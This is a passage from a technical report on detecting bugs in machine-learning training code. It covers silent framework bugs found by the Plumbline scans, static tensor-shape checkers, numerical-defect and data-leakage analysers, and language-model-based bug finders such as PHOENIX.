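where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref the reference gradient and ‖·‖ the length of the list seen as a vector. Plumbline measures two sources of noise, the value of s between two runs of the unchanged recipe and the value that low-precision arithmetic alone produces in the reference. A group fails when s exceeds four times the larger of them. In runs without a known defect, s reached at most 3.44 times the noise. A defect whose effect stays below four times the noise will pass.

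In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied the system to five newly released language models and three training frameworks (AutoModel, Megatron-SWIFT and Miles). Two of the models came from DeepSeek, and one each from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhipu's GLM team. They tested 13 combinations of model and framework, because gpt-oss-20b ran only on Miles. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, counting a cause that appeared on two frameworks as two problems. Developers had fixed or received reports of 42, and Amazon's team was the first to raise eight of those.

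The table shows which part of the scan found each problem first, with silent problems in brackets. The lifecycle checks cover data, loading, saving, exporting and weight updates. The last group of checks trains whole models and tests whether a run follows its recipe and stays stable to the end.

| What goes wrong | Lifecycle checks | Step check | Reading the code | Whole runs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
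| Training text or loss mask departs from the official version | 11 (11) | – | – | 1 | 12 (11) |
| Layers fail when several processors share them, documents share a sequence or a different routine runs them | – | 9 (5) | 1 (1) | 4 | 14 (6) |
| Trouble appears only at certain text lengths | – | – | – | 9 (1) | 9 (1) |
| Weight updates disappear or go wrong | 3 (3) | 1 (1) | – | 3 | 7 (4) |
| A resumed run starts from a state other than the saved one | 5 (5) | – | – | – | 5 (5) |
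| Changing the file format changes the model | 7 (4) | – | 2 (1) | 1 | 10 (5) |
| Runs on several machines freeze or never start | – | – | 1 | 3 | 4 (0) |
| All problems | 26 (23) | 10 (6) | 4 (2) | 21 (1) | 61 (32) |

Whole runs were good at exposing crashes, hangs and out-of-memory errors, but only one of the 32 silent problems was first found by a whole run. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed the whole-run checks.

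The loss mask selects the tokens the model learns to predict. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model was not trained on when to stop. Lost weight updates are just as hard to notice. Training often stores weights in bf16, a format with about two significant decimal digits, in which the next number after 0.5 is about 0.504. Adding an update of 0.000005 to 0.5 gives 0.5 again. In one run with a learning rate of that size, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value, while the loss looked normal.

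The most striking case is a fault in the loading code for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each layer of the model chooses among 32 subnetworks, called experts. The code transposed one weight matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. Because the matrices are square, their shapes stayed correct and no shape check could detect the error. The run started at a loss of 17.08, whereas a correctly loaded model starts at 1.48. Even a model that gave equal probability to 200,000 possible tokens would start at only ln 200,000, or about 12.2. But the loss then fell, and the run passed the whole-run checks. An agent reading the conversion code found the fault, and the step check confirmed it.

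Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed this at once, but the whole-run checks missed it because they do not test the value of the loss. Wen and colleagues record how each run compares with an earlier accepted one but do not yet pass or fail it on that basis. Their results may therefore understate how much can be learned from a loss curve when there is a good one to compare it with, though a new model often has no such curve.

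The counts come from Plumbline's developers, who don't estimate how many faults their checks missed or how much the silent ones would have harmed a finished model. The step check also cannot detect a bug in the reference implementation if the framework runs the same code. Transformers had no reference implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the time, so the step check could not verify that model's layers. Plumbline can still compare each setting with the framework's unchanged recipe, but both use the code under test, so it records the result without a verdict.

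## Can tensor shape errors be found before a program runs?

Many shape errors can be found before a program runs, because the shapes in a program usually depend on a few whole numbers and not on the contents of its tensors. Humbatova's survey found that shape errors that crash a program are usually easy to fix. But a mismatch in the code that scores a model after training can end a run that took days. A shape checker works out the shape of each tensor from the shapes of the inputs and tests whether each operation accepts them.

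### The rule for each operation

A matrix product multiplies each row of the left matrix by each column of the right one, entry by entry, and adds up the products, so the left matrix's rows must be as long as the right matrix's columns. Matrices of shapes (m, n) and (p, q) can be multiplied only if n = p, and the result has shape (m, q).

Concatenation joins tensors along one axis, and their sizes along all other axes must match. Placing a (p, r) matrix on top of a (q, s) matrix requires r = s and gives the shape (p + q, r).

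Reshape keeps the entries in order and lays them out in new dimensions, so the number of entries cannot change. Going from (s₁, …, s_j) to (t₁, …, t_k) requires

s₁ · s₂ · … · s_j = t₁ · t₂ · … · t_k

PyTorch lets the programmer write −1 for one dimension of a reshaped tensor and computes its size by division, so the product of the other dimensions must divide the tensor's number of elements exactly.

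Broadcasting is the automatic stretching of dimensions of size 1 when a program adds, subtracts or multiplies two tensors entry by entry. The library lines up the two shapes from the right and puts a 1 wherever the shorter shape has run out. Paszke and Saeta (2021), in *Tensors Fitting Perfectly*, give the rule as a formula. If a and b are the two sizes in some position and c is the size of the result there, then

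(a = b or a = 1 or b = 1) and c = max(a, b)

*Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, 2026) gives an example of broadcasting in which adding tensors of shapes (5, 3, 1, 10) and (3, 4, 10) produces a tensor of shape (5, 3, 4, 10). The broadcasting rule is easy to misremember. In their introduction, Paszke and Saeta describe adding a vector of length n to an n-by-m matrix by repeating the vector m times, but by their own formula this addition fails unless n = m or one of the two is 1.

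### A three-layer network by hand

Suppose the digit reader has three layers with 120, 80 and 10 outputs, and let b be the number of images in a batch.

| Step | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reshape (b, 28, 28) to (b, 784) | b · 28 · 28 = b · 784 | (b, 784) |
| Multiply by weights (784, 120) | 784 = 784 | (b, 120) |
| Add weights (120), apply relu | 120 = 120 | (b, 120) |
| Multiply by weights (120, 80) | 120 = 120 | (b, 80) |
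| Add weights (80), apply relu | 80 = 80 | (b, 80) |
| Multiply by weights (80, 10) | 80 = 80 | (b, 10) |
| Add weights (10) | 10 = 10 | (b, 10) |

Every constraint holds for every b, so the network accepts batches of any size. If someone cuts the second layer to 60 outputs and forgets to change the third, the last product requires 60 = 80. That is false for every b, so the mistake can be found without any images.

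Other mistakes depend on b. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network Training Code* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) shows a script that fixes the batch size at 64 by calling reshape(64, −1). The MNIST training set has 60,000 digits, which make 937 batches of 64 and a last batch of 32. That last batch has 32 · 784 = 25,088 entries, and 64 divides this number, so the reshape succeeds and returns the shape (64, 392). The first layer needs 784 entries per row, so the program crashes there, after training on 937 batches.

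### What makes the check hard

Python code rarely states which variables hold tensors or what shapes they have, and it often passes functions as values. In an example in *Ariadne* (Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues, 2018), the script passes its model-building function to a TensorFlow object, and TensorFlow later calls the function from inside its own code. To follow that call, an analyser has to track which function was passed to which object. It also needs a description of TensorFlow's behaviour, because it usually does not have the source.

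Some tensor shapes depend on the input data. An image file can have from one channel (black and white) to four (colors and transparency), and the number isn't known until the program opens the file. Other shapes depend on a tensor's values. Using a true/false mask to select entries from a matrix gives a list whose length is the number of true values in the mask.

Branches multiply the number of paths a shape analysis may have to check. Jhoo and colleagues describe a network of 24 blocks, each of which randomly applies or skips its layer, so it has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible paths.

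Reshape is hard to check when several dimensions are unknown, because its constraint then equates products of unknown whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution. In *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking*, Hattori, Kobayashi and Sato (2022) therefore treat shape inference as undecidable in general. In the three-layer network, b appears on both sides of the constraint and cancels, and most real programs have similarly simple constraints. The tools below use this simplicity in different ways.

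### Following shapes through the program

Ariadne, from IBM Research, translates Python into the internal form of WALA, an existing analysis framework for Java and JavaScript. WALA works out which functions call which and which variables may refer to the same object, and Ariadne uses this information to track each tensor's type through the program. Dolby and colleagues present early results but no benchmark.

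It is unclear how much work Ariadne requires of the programmer. Verma and Su (2020) claim in *ShapeFlow* that Ariadne's example program needs annotations on 16 of 36 lines, but Dolby and colleagues write that the programmer declares the format of the input data and the analysis infers the rest. The count of 16 may include types that Ariadne was supposed to infer.

A later tool, Pythia, extends this work. Hattori and colleagues explain that it tracks values through a TensorFlow program as far as it can, marks a shape as unknown when it cannot determine it, and relies heavily on the shapes that TensorFlow programmers tend to write down. Jhoo and colleagues, who developed a competing tool, list simple programs that Pythia gets wrong. It misses errors after indexing, slicing and the remainder operation. It also raises a false alarm on a program that sets a variable to 1 and then, in a branch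 that always runs, to 4, presumably because it keeps both values. Jhoo and colleagues do not measure how often real programs contain such code.

ShapeFlow runs the program but replaces TensorFlow with a copy whose functions compute only shapes. Its max-pooling function, for instance, computes the output's shape from the input's shape alone. The programmer changes one import line and adds no annotations. ShapeFlow computes no gradients, since training doesn't change any shapes.

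Verma and Su tested ShapeFlow on 52 programs from earlier bug studies. It missed one shape error and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. On average, it reached the error 499 times faster than TensorFlow running on the full dataset, and 24 times faster than TensorFlow running on part of it. The 499-fold average is misleading because one program sped up by a factor of 23,532. If the average covers all 52 programs, the other 51 sped up by an average factor of about 47. The 24-fold figure is closer to what careful programmers would gain, since most would try a small sample first.

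ShapeFlow checks only the path that the program takes on the data it receives. If the test data contain no short final batch, it misses the reshape(64, −1) error.

### Giving the constraints to a solver

PyTea, the tool that Jhoo and colleagues built, covers untried paths by collecting constraints along each one. It translates the Python code into a small language of tensor operations. It unrolls loops whose length is fixed, and analyses the loop over the dataset twice, once with a full batch and once with a smaller final batch. Each path gives two sets of conditions. H holds the facts about the inputs and the branches taken, such as "the image has 1 to 4 channels", and S holds the requirements of the operations. PyTea then gives the SMT solver Z3 the formula

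H and not S

If the formula has no solution, that path has no shape error. A solution is a concrete input that causes a shape error. If H alone has no solution, the program can never take that path. If Z3 runs out of time, PyTea returns "don't know".

To limit the number of paths, PyTea merges two branches when they have no side effects, return the same shapes and impose constraints that do not depend on which branch runs. It can therefore merge the branches in each of the 24 random blocks, because a block returns a tensor of the same shape whether or not it applies its layer.

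Of the 11 example projects that PyTorch's developers publish, PyTea analyzed six without changes and three after someone bypassed complicated data preparation. It could not handle the other two. Each successful analysis took under 2.5 seconds. In all nine projects, PyTea caught an error that its developers had planted just before the loss calculation, and it raised no false alarms on the original code. It also found the cause of all six shape errors that its developers collected from Stack Overflow. Each planted error was a size off by one, so these errors test whether PyTea can follow a whole network more than whether it can catch unusual bugs. A more telling result is that PyTea found an existing fault in one of the published projects. The project loaded images without converting them to color and would have crashed on a black-and-white one, and the fault had been there since its first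 version.

Jhoo and colleagues classify PyTea as a bug-finder rather than a verifier because it can in principle miss errors and raise false alarms. It assumes fixed command-line settings and doesn't track tensor values. One of their programs selects entries with a mask and reshapes the result to 2b rows. The mask always selects 4b² − 4b entries, which fill 2b rows of 2b − 2, so the reshape is correct, but PyTea cannot confirm this without tracking the mask's values.

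Tensors Fitting Perfectly, which Paszke and Saeta wrote at Google for the programming language Swift, uses the same solver but reports an error only when it can prove that the program must fail. It checks whether

H and S

has a solution, and raises an error only if there is none. Take a program that reads an image of 28 by 28 pixels with c channels and reshapes it to 784 entries. The constraint is c · 784 = 784. PyTea reports an error, because c = 3 violates it. Tensors Fitting Perfectly stays silent, because c = 1 satisfies it. Which is preferable depends on whether color images will ever reach the program, and the code doesn't settle that.

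The tool takes its constraints from assertions inside the library's functions, so anyone who writes a new layer can extend the tool by adding ordinary assertions. It replaces each loop with a choice between skipping the body and running it twice, for the first and last iterations. The second run starts from tensors of unknown shape, which avoids false alarms but loses track of any shape that changes gradually in the loop. A programmer can leave a blank for a size, and the solver, Z3, fills it in. In one example, it works out that a layer needs 320 inputs because the previous step produces 8 · 8 · 5 values per image. Paszke and Saeta report no benchmark results, only that Z3 had solved every representative example they tried.

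### Shapes as types

Other systems besides TorchLean make a tensor's shape part of its type. Idris, for instance, has dependent types, which can contain values such as a matrix's height. Suwa and Igarashi illustrate the extra work this can require with a function that stacks matrices B, C and B, then multiplies A by the stack. If B has m rows and C has k, the stack has m + k + m rows, but the programmer has declared that A has k + 2m columns. The compiler does not treat these numbers as equal without a proof that m + k + m = k + 2m. The proof covers matrices of every size, but a small change to the program may require a new proof.

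Dex, which Google researchers presented in 2019, makes the set of valid indices part of an array's type. A loop can use one index on two arrays only if both have the same index type. Paszke and Saeta object that languages like Dex can't help the thousands of people who write NumPy programs, because many common operations would make type checking undecidable.

Hattori and colleagues' tool, GraTen, infers tensor shapes in OCaml programs and adds run-time checks where inference fails. One of their examples takes a whole number s and a vector. Its first step divides the vector's length by s, and its second accepts only vectors of length 10. GraTen infers that length/s must equal 10, so it rejects a call with s = 1 and a vector of length 20. If the program has a branch that skips the first step when s is 1, GraTen can't infer this relation. It then inserts an assertion that stops the program before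 the second step unless the length is 10. Annotating the length after the branch restores the inference and removes the assertion. Hattori and colleagues prove the type system sound, so any shape error it misses will stop the program at an assertion.

GraTen was tested on 26 example programs, some of them first rewritten to avoid features it does not support. Ten needed no annotations or assertions, and seven needed annotations but no assertions. The other nine kept at least one assertion, for instance because they loaded a tensor of unknown shape from a file. In one 224-line program, two annotations removed 38 of the 40 assertions. But GraTen can accept a wrong annotation. If someone declares that transposing a matrix leaves its shape unchanged, GraTen adds an assertion instead of rejecting the code, because the claim is true for square matrices.

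Suwa and Igarashi avoid having to prove that size expressions are equal by splitting the program into two stages. The first runs during compilation and computes only with sizes, and the second does the tensor arithmetic. In the stacking example, the programmer supplies k = 1 and m = 2. The compiler evaluates both m + k + m and k + 2m, finds that each is 5, and produces code for matrices of exactly those sizes. Broadcasting becomes an ordinary function from two shapes to a third. Suwa and Igarashi prove that any code the first stage produces is free of shape errors.

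That proof covers the core language, but not yet Horsea, the more convenient language built on top of it for programmers. Suwa and Igarashi translated ten programs from the OCaml version of PyTorch into Horsea by hand. The compiler inferred 429 of the 475 size arguments, which left 46 to write by hand along with 52 shape descriptions, or about one size or shape per dozen lines of code. Because the original programs already worked, the experiment shows that Horsea can express them, but not how many bugs it would catch. The guarantee also applies only to the sizes the programmer supplies, so library developers still need proofs that cover all sizes. If sizes arrive while the program is running, the system can compile a new version for them then, and any mismatch appears before the heavy computation begins.

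| Tool | Does a clean result rule out shape errors? | Work for the programmer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | No proof | Declares input formats, perhaps more | Not measured |
| Pythia | No | Relies on shapes already in the code | Yes, in a small example |
| ShapeFlow | Only for the inputs tried | Changes one import, supplies sample data | None on 52 programs |
| PyTea | No, but it missed none in its tests | Changed 3 of 11 projects | Possible, none seen |
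| Tensors Fitting Perfectly | No, by design | Optional assertions | Designed to avoid them, not measured |
| GraTen | Yes, apart from the assertions it inserts | Annotated 11 of 26 programs | Mostly become assertions |
| Horsea | Yes for the given sizes, with a proof of the core only | About one size or shape per 12 lines | None about shapes, by design |

All seven tools depend on handwritten descriptions of a tensor library, and the real library may behave differently. PyTea models PyTorch with 34 basic operations, and GraTen reads the library's types from files that its developers prepared. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) discusses a bug in PyTorch's EmbeddingBag, which looks up and combines rows of a table. One of its arguments makes sense only when the input has one dimension, but PyTorch's Python layer and the C++ code beneath it did not enforce this rule consistently. A user's program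 can therefore satisfy the documented constraint and still fail inside the framework.

### What Python programmers use

The tools with proofs behind them don't check Python, in which most people write machine-learning code. Python programmers instead tend to check shapes at run time, as early as possible. A widely used library for this is jaxtyping, which works with JAX, PyTorch and NumPy. The programmer writes the expected shape into a function's signature:

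```python
@jaxtyped(typechecker=beartype)
def mean_error(pred: Float[Tensor, "batch"],
               label: Float[Tensor, "batch"]):
    return ((pred - label) ** 2).mean()
```

Each time the program calls the function, the library checks that both tensors have one dimension and that "batch" stands for the same size in both. Unlike a comment, such an annotation cannot go out of date unnoticed as long as something calls the function. But these checks cannot find errors in functions that the program has not yet called.

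JAX and PyTorch can also run a model on shapes alone, as ShapeFlow does. JAX's eval_shape function returns the shapes a computation would produce, and PyTorch has a "meta" device on which tensors have shapes but no contents. Combined with jaxtyping, such a run checks a large model quickly and without a graphics card. Before optimising a program, compilers also infer each operation's output shape from its input shapes and check that the sizes are compatible (*Deep Learning Compilers*, 2026).

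Python's type system has been able to express some array shapes since version 3.11 (2022), which added variadic generics, types that take any number of parameters. A programmer can use them to define an array type with one parameter per dimension. A type checker such as mypy or Pyright can then verify, without running the program, that arrays passed to a function expecting shapes (m, n) and (n, q) have the same n. The 2022 design does not include arithmetic on sizes, so it cannot express the size p + q that results from a concatenation or the products of sizes in a reshape. PyTorch also declares its tensors as a single type with no shape parameters, so a standard checker cannot find a shape mismatch in ordinary PyTorch code.

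### Wrong programs with legal shapes

All of these methods check whether an operation will accept its inputs, but a faulty program can pass that check. Suppose a network predicts one number for each of 32 examples and returns them in the shape (32, 1), while the labels have the shape (32). When the program subtracts the labels from the predictions, broadcasting treats the labels as having the shape (1, 32), so the difference has the shape (32, 32). Each row holds one prediction minus all 32 labels. The program then squares these 1,024 numbers and takes their mean, which is a single number, just as it would be if the shapes had matched.

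With n examples, predictions pᵢ and labels yⱼ, the program minimises

L = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − yⱼ)²

The derivative with respect to pᵢ is (2/n) · (pᵢ − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean of the labels in the batch, so training pushes every prediction towards ȳ. With two examples labeled 1 and 2, perfect predictions give a loss of 0.5, while predicting 1.5 for both gives 0.25. The loss still falls during training, but the model learns to predict the same value for every input.

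A checker that applies only the broadcasting rule will accept this program. The jaxtyping annotation above catches the error because pred has two dimensions and the function allows only one. PyTorch's squared-error function also prints a warning when the two shapes differ, but subtracting the tensors directly produces no warning. Switching off broadcasting would prevent the error too, but it would also break a lot of correct code, including every addition of weights in the three-layer network.

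Other mistakes can go undetected when dimensions have equal sizes. Hattori and colleagues point out that mixing up the height and width of square images causes no error but makes the network worse. The transposed matrices in the loading code for gpt-oss-20b were also square. Even when the sizes differ, a programmer can confuse reshape with transpose and still get a result of the right shape. Transposing a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), while reshaping it to (3, 2) gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). PyTea's rule for transpose covers only the shape of the result, not where the entries end up.

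### Names for dimensions

Named dimensions address some of these cases by giving each axis a meaning as well as a size. In Ariadne, a programmer can declare that a batch of digit images has the type [batch, y(28) * x(28)], where the second axis holds 28 rows of 28 pixels. When the program reshapes this to (batch, 28, 28, 1), the analysis can infer that the second axis is y and the third is x. If a later operation expects x before y, the names conflict even though the sizes match.

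Naming the axes also fixes the broadcasting example if the library aligns axes by name. Predictions with axes (batch, output) and labels with axis (batch) then match on batch. The remaining output axis has size 1, so the difference has shape (32, 1). PyTorch added experimental support for named dimensions in 2019.

How much protection dimension names give depends on how the library treats them. In jaxtyping, a name stands for a size. If a function expects "batch height width" and receives 28-by-28 images with height and width exchanged, the check assigns 28 to both names and passes. A system that stores the names with the tensor would catch the exchange, as long as every function along the way preserves them.

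Someone must also attach the axis names correctly. Data and weights files often contain only numbers and sizes, so a programmer who misunderstands the layout will probably attach the wrong names, and the program will be consistently wrong. Axis names for the gpt-oss-20b matrices would have helped only if the developer had taken them from the model's official description. An axis name also doesn't describe the order of the entries along the axis. Some image libraries store colors as red, green and blue and others as blue, green and red, but in both cases the axis is called "channel" and has size 3.

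## What else can static analysis find in training scripts?

Shape checkers analyse only the sizes of tensors. Other static analysers track the range of values in a tensor, how data flows from a file to the model, or the order in which a script calls library functions. Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of its alarms that point to real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm.

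### Numbers that overflow or become undefined

A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so exp(x) overflows to infinity once x passes about 88.7. The logarithm of 0 gives minus infinity, and 0 times infinity gives NaN. A NaN in the loss usually spreads to the gradients, and the next update writes it into the weights. These errors can first appear days into a training run, or only after deployment, when an unusual input arrives.

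Two tools, DEBAR and RANUM, look for these defects before training. Both apply interval analysis to the network's graph of operations, starting from ranges the user gives for the inputs and weights. They raise an alarm if an operation's input range includes values it can't handle.

*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces RANUM with a real program that has two inputs and two classes. The program computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. All inputs and weights are assumed to lie between −10 and 10.

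| Step | Range |
|---|---|
| Multiply an input by a weight | [−100, 100] |
| Add the two products | [−200, 200] |
| Add another weight | [−210, 210] |
| Apply softmax | [0, 1] |
| Take the logarithm | Alarm, because 0 is in the range |

Softmax never returns 0 in exact arithmetic, but it can with rounding. RANUM confirms this by searching for concrete values. In this example it finds weights that turn the input (10, −10) into the scores 100.9 and −100.9. The second probability is then about 10⁻⁸⁸, which rounds to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The loss multiplies the logarithm of that 0 by a label of 0, which gives NaN.

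RANUM also tries to construct a training example that leads to the faulty weights, and it succeeded in 93% of runs. But it trains for only one step on one example, so the result shows that training can reach such weights without showing that ordinary training is likely to reach them.

DEBAR, a tool presented by Zhang, Ren and colleagues in *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (2020), avoids some of the false alarms of plain interval analysis by also recording linear relations between values. The paper illustrates this with code that divides by the area of a rectangle whose edges are c − o and c + o, where c is the center and o an offset. If c lies between −1 and 1 and o between 1 and 2, interval analysis places the edges in [−3, 0] and [0, 3], so it puts the width in [0, 6] and warns of a division by zero. DEBAR finds that the width is (c + o) − (c − o) = 2o, which is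 at least 2.

Zhang and colleagues ran DEBAR on 57 networks, averaging about 12 seconds each. It raised 313 correct alarms and 230 false ones, a precision of 58%. They report an accuracy of 93%, but this counts 2,760 safe operations that raised no alarm. One network accounts for 202 of the correct alarms, and a single bug can cause several. Half of the false alarms came from operations that select entries by index. DEBAR doesn't determine which entries the program will select, so it merges the ranges of all of them.

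DEBAR has a recall of 100% by design, since its intervals include every possible value. This holds only for the operations it checks, mainly exponentials, logarithms, divisions and square roots, and only if values stay within the ranges the user supplies. Zhang and colleagues assumed a range of −1 to 1 for weights that start at zero, but training could push a weight outside it.

RANUM found all 79 known defects in a collection of 63 programs, while DEBAR found 48. DEBAR missed the rest because it can't handle PyTorch's dynamic graphs, which programs build as they run. Every program in the collection has a defect, so this comparison gives little evidence about false alarms.

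Even a correct alarm may not call for a repair. Li and colleagues compared RANUM's suggested repairs with what developers had done in 53 cases, and judged that 13 needed no repair. In some of these, the project used the network only with fixed weights that didn't trigger the defect. In two other cases the developers' repair was better. RANUM proposed replacing any value below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶ before taking the logarithm, which blocks the gradient for small values. The developers had added 10⁻⁶ to every value, which lets the gradient through.

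### Test data that reaches training

A test score is a fair estimate only if training made no use of the test data. When it does, the script has data leakage. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, give an example with 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers, where each row has a random label from two classes. No model can predict these labels better than chance, so the accuracy should be about 50%, but the script reports 76%. The fault is in the order of its steps, which are essentially these:

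```python
selector = SelectKBest(k=25).fit(X, y)
X_small = selector.transform(X)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_small, y)
```

The first line picks the 25 columns that best match the labels across all 200 rows. Among 10,000 random columns, some match well by chance. Because the script chose them using every row, they also match in the rows that later become the test set.

Yang and colleagues detect this by first sorting functions in the Python libraries NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn by hand, according to how they treat rows. The transform function handles each row separately, so it can't carry information from one row to another. The fit function combines many rows, as does taking a mean or a maximum. Some functions also create new rows from old ones, for example to enlarge a rare class. The analysis then follows each dataset through the script and raises an alarm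 if test rows can influence the training data through a function that combines rows. If the script splits the data first and calls fit only on the training rows, test rows can't influence the training data through fit.

The tool also detects two simpler kinds of leakage. In one, the same rows appear in both the training and the test data. In the other, a script scores several models on the same test set and keeps no fresh data for a final test. The model with the highest score will look better than it is, because its score is partly luck.

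Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.9% with very few false alarms. They then analyzed more than 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, and found leakage in nearly 30%. Some of these notebooks may still report nearly correct scores, because preparing training and test data together often changes the score very little when the two sets are similar. The tool deliberately ignores the removal of rows, a possible source of leakage, because data scientists remove rows so often that the alarms would not be useful.

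### Rules about how a network is built

Other checkers look for combinations of layers and calls that are usually mistakes. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021) presents NeuraLint, which translates a program into a graph and applies rules that each transform the graph wherever a particular pattern appears. When no more rules apply, NeuraLint lists the faults and inefficiencies in each component of the graph.

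A rule of this type could forbid two weight layers in a row without a relu between them. If U and V are the two weight tables, the layers compute (xU)V, which equals x(UV), so a single layer with weights UV could replace them. The shapes are correct and the program trains, but the extra layer is probably an oversight. Engineers do sometimes use two narrow tables on purpose to reduce the number of weights. Structural rules like this describe good practice, so an alarm means only that someone should look at the code.

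Hong, Sun and colleagues, in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, derived their rules from users' mistakes. They narrowed 14,523 posts on PyTorch's forum down to 365 silent bugs. One recurring mistake is to apply softmax before PyTorch's cross-entropy loss, which already includes it. The first softmax outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so with ten classes the second can't give the correct class a probability above e/(e + 9), or about 0.23. The loss therefore can't fall below about 1.46, however good the model is.

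Their tool, PySIAssist, builds one graph of the orders in which statements can run and another of how data passes between them, then searches both for 12 patterns, such as a missing call to reset the gradients. Hong and colleagues tested it on 192 pieces of code, 129 with a bug and 63 without, and measured 92.4% precision and 85.3% recall.

Both figures would probably be lower in everyday use. The test included only bugs that match the 12 patterns, and the patterns in the study cover about half of the 365 bugs, so recall across all of them would be at most about 42%. Precision also depends on how common bugs are. The results imply about nine false alarms on the 63 correct pieces of code, or one in seven. At that rate, if a tenth of the code PySIAssist checked were faulty, its precision would be about 40%. Ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms, however, because the correct samples were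 repaired versions of faulty code and closely resembled it.

### Misused library functions

A library function's contract is the set of conditions its caller must meet. Python's os.listdir, for example, requires a path to an existing directory. In *Demystifying API misuses in deep learning applications*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) count only contract violations as API misuse, and exclude calls that are legal but don't do what the program needs. They collected 143 misuses from 39 popular TensorFlow projects. Of these, 49 involved deep-learning libraries, 76 involved other outside libraries and 18 involved the project's own functions.

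Most of the misuses (132, or 92.3%) stopped the program with an error. The other 11 caused memory leaks, slow execution or race conditions, in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. The share of crashes is high partly because misuse was defined as breaking a function's contract, and functions often check for this and raise an error. In the study of Transformers and vLLM, which defined API misuse more broadly, misuse was a major cause of silent bugs.

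The team then ran 2021 versions of four widely used Python analysers, mypy, pyright, pyre-check and pylint. Together they missed 137 of the 143 misuses (95.8%). Two of the six they caught were arguments of the wrong type passed to a project's own functions. In the other four, a program opened a file as text and passed it to pickle.load, which needs a file opened in binary mode. The analysers caught none of the 49 misuses of deep-learning libraries.

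Most of the conditions for using deep-learning libraries correctly are in documentation written for people, and a type checker can't check a condition that no type expresses. Better type declarations would catch more misuses, but not all of them. For example, whether a path leads to a directory depends on the machine that runs the program.

### Language models as analysers

A language model can read both code and documentation, so it doesn't need a hand-written rule for every function. Hong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list possible problems in their 192 pieces of code and measured a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 51.9%. This is a weak result, since a tool that flagged every piece as faulty would have had a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. But the study used early versions of ChatGPT, and newer models may do much better.

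PHOENIX, the tool in *Rise From The Ashes*, uses a newer model, GPT-5.4, and gives it a narrower task. It analyses PyTorch's own code rather than training scripts. PHOENIX starts from 40 past bug fixes in PyTorch and 16 general types of security weakness. For each fix or weakness, the model summarizes the mistake and names a function where a similar one might occur. PHOENIX retrieves that function's code, and the model records how properties such as shape and memory layout should pass between the Python, C++ and graphics-card code. The model then checks this record for inconsistencies.

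PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, and its developers judged 31 to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of these and accepted 20 fixes. One bug was in the gradient code for three-dimensional average pooling, an operation that replaces blocks of values with their mean. To find the data for image n in a batch, the code should have skipped n · D · H · W · C numbers, where D, H and W are the depth, height and width and C is the number of channels. The code left out D, so it could read gradients from the wrong place without any error message.

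Two older analysers did far worse on the same code. Bandit, which looks for security problems in Python, raised 172 alarms and found one real bug. The Clang Static Analyzer, which checks C++, raised 218 alarms, all of them false. Neither tool was built to find errors in tensor operations. When the developers removed the step that retrieves the actual code, 26 of 43 alarms were false, because the model described code that didn't exist.

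PHOENIX's recall is unknown, but it misses many bugs. Two tools that generate and run test programs found 20 bugs in PyTorch, and PHOENIX found only one of those. This method would also be harder to use on a training script, which usually has no documented contract or long history of fixes.

### What an alarm-free script guarantees

None of these tools proves that a script is correct. Interval analysis comes closest. If DEBAR or RANUM raises no alarm, and the tool models each operation correctly, none of the operations it checks can fail for any input and weights in the given ranges. The network may still compute the wrong thing. The leakage detector and the rule-based checkers give no such guarantee, since an unlabeled function or an unusually written call can hide a fault. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so PHOENIX processes each of its starting examples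 ten times.

All these tools also need a rule that separates faulty code from correct code, and many training mistakes break no rule of Python or PyTorch. Skipping the gradient reset is a bug in most scripts, but correct gradient accumulation also skips it between micro-batches. The loss-averaging bug in Transformers broke no rule of Python or PyTorch either. To detect it, an analyser would need a rule that accumulation should give the same gradient as the full batch.

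Unsuitable settings, such as a learning rate that is too high, caused 40 of the 365 silent bugs that Hong and colleagues collected. PySIAssist has no pattern for them, because a value that ruins one model can suit another. Some kinds of leakage also depend on what the data mean. A script that predicts share prices should not split its rows at random, because the model could then train on Thursday's prices and be tested on Wednesday's. The same splitting code is fine for handwritten digits.

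## Does automatic differentiation compute the right gradient?

Gradient code has an exact specification because calculus determines the derivative of the loss, whereas many other training mistakes break no rule that a tool could check. Researchers have proved that several versions of automatic differentiation (AD) meet this specification. The proofs don't cover the frameworks people use for training, and testers have found more than a hundred bugs in their gradient code.

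### Forward and reverse mode

The program for f(x) = (3x + 1)² performs three elementary operations, each with a known derivative. At x = 2, AD can apply the chain rule to them in either direction:

| Step | Value | Forward mode: derivative of this value with respect to x | Reverse mode: derivative of y with respect to this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 14 · 3 = 42 |
| u = 3x | 6 | 3 · 1 = 3 | 14 · 1 = 14 |
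| v = u + 1 | 7 | 1 · 3 = 3 | 1 · (2 · 7) = 14 |
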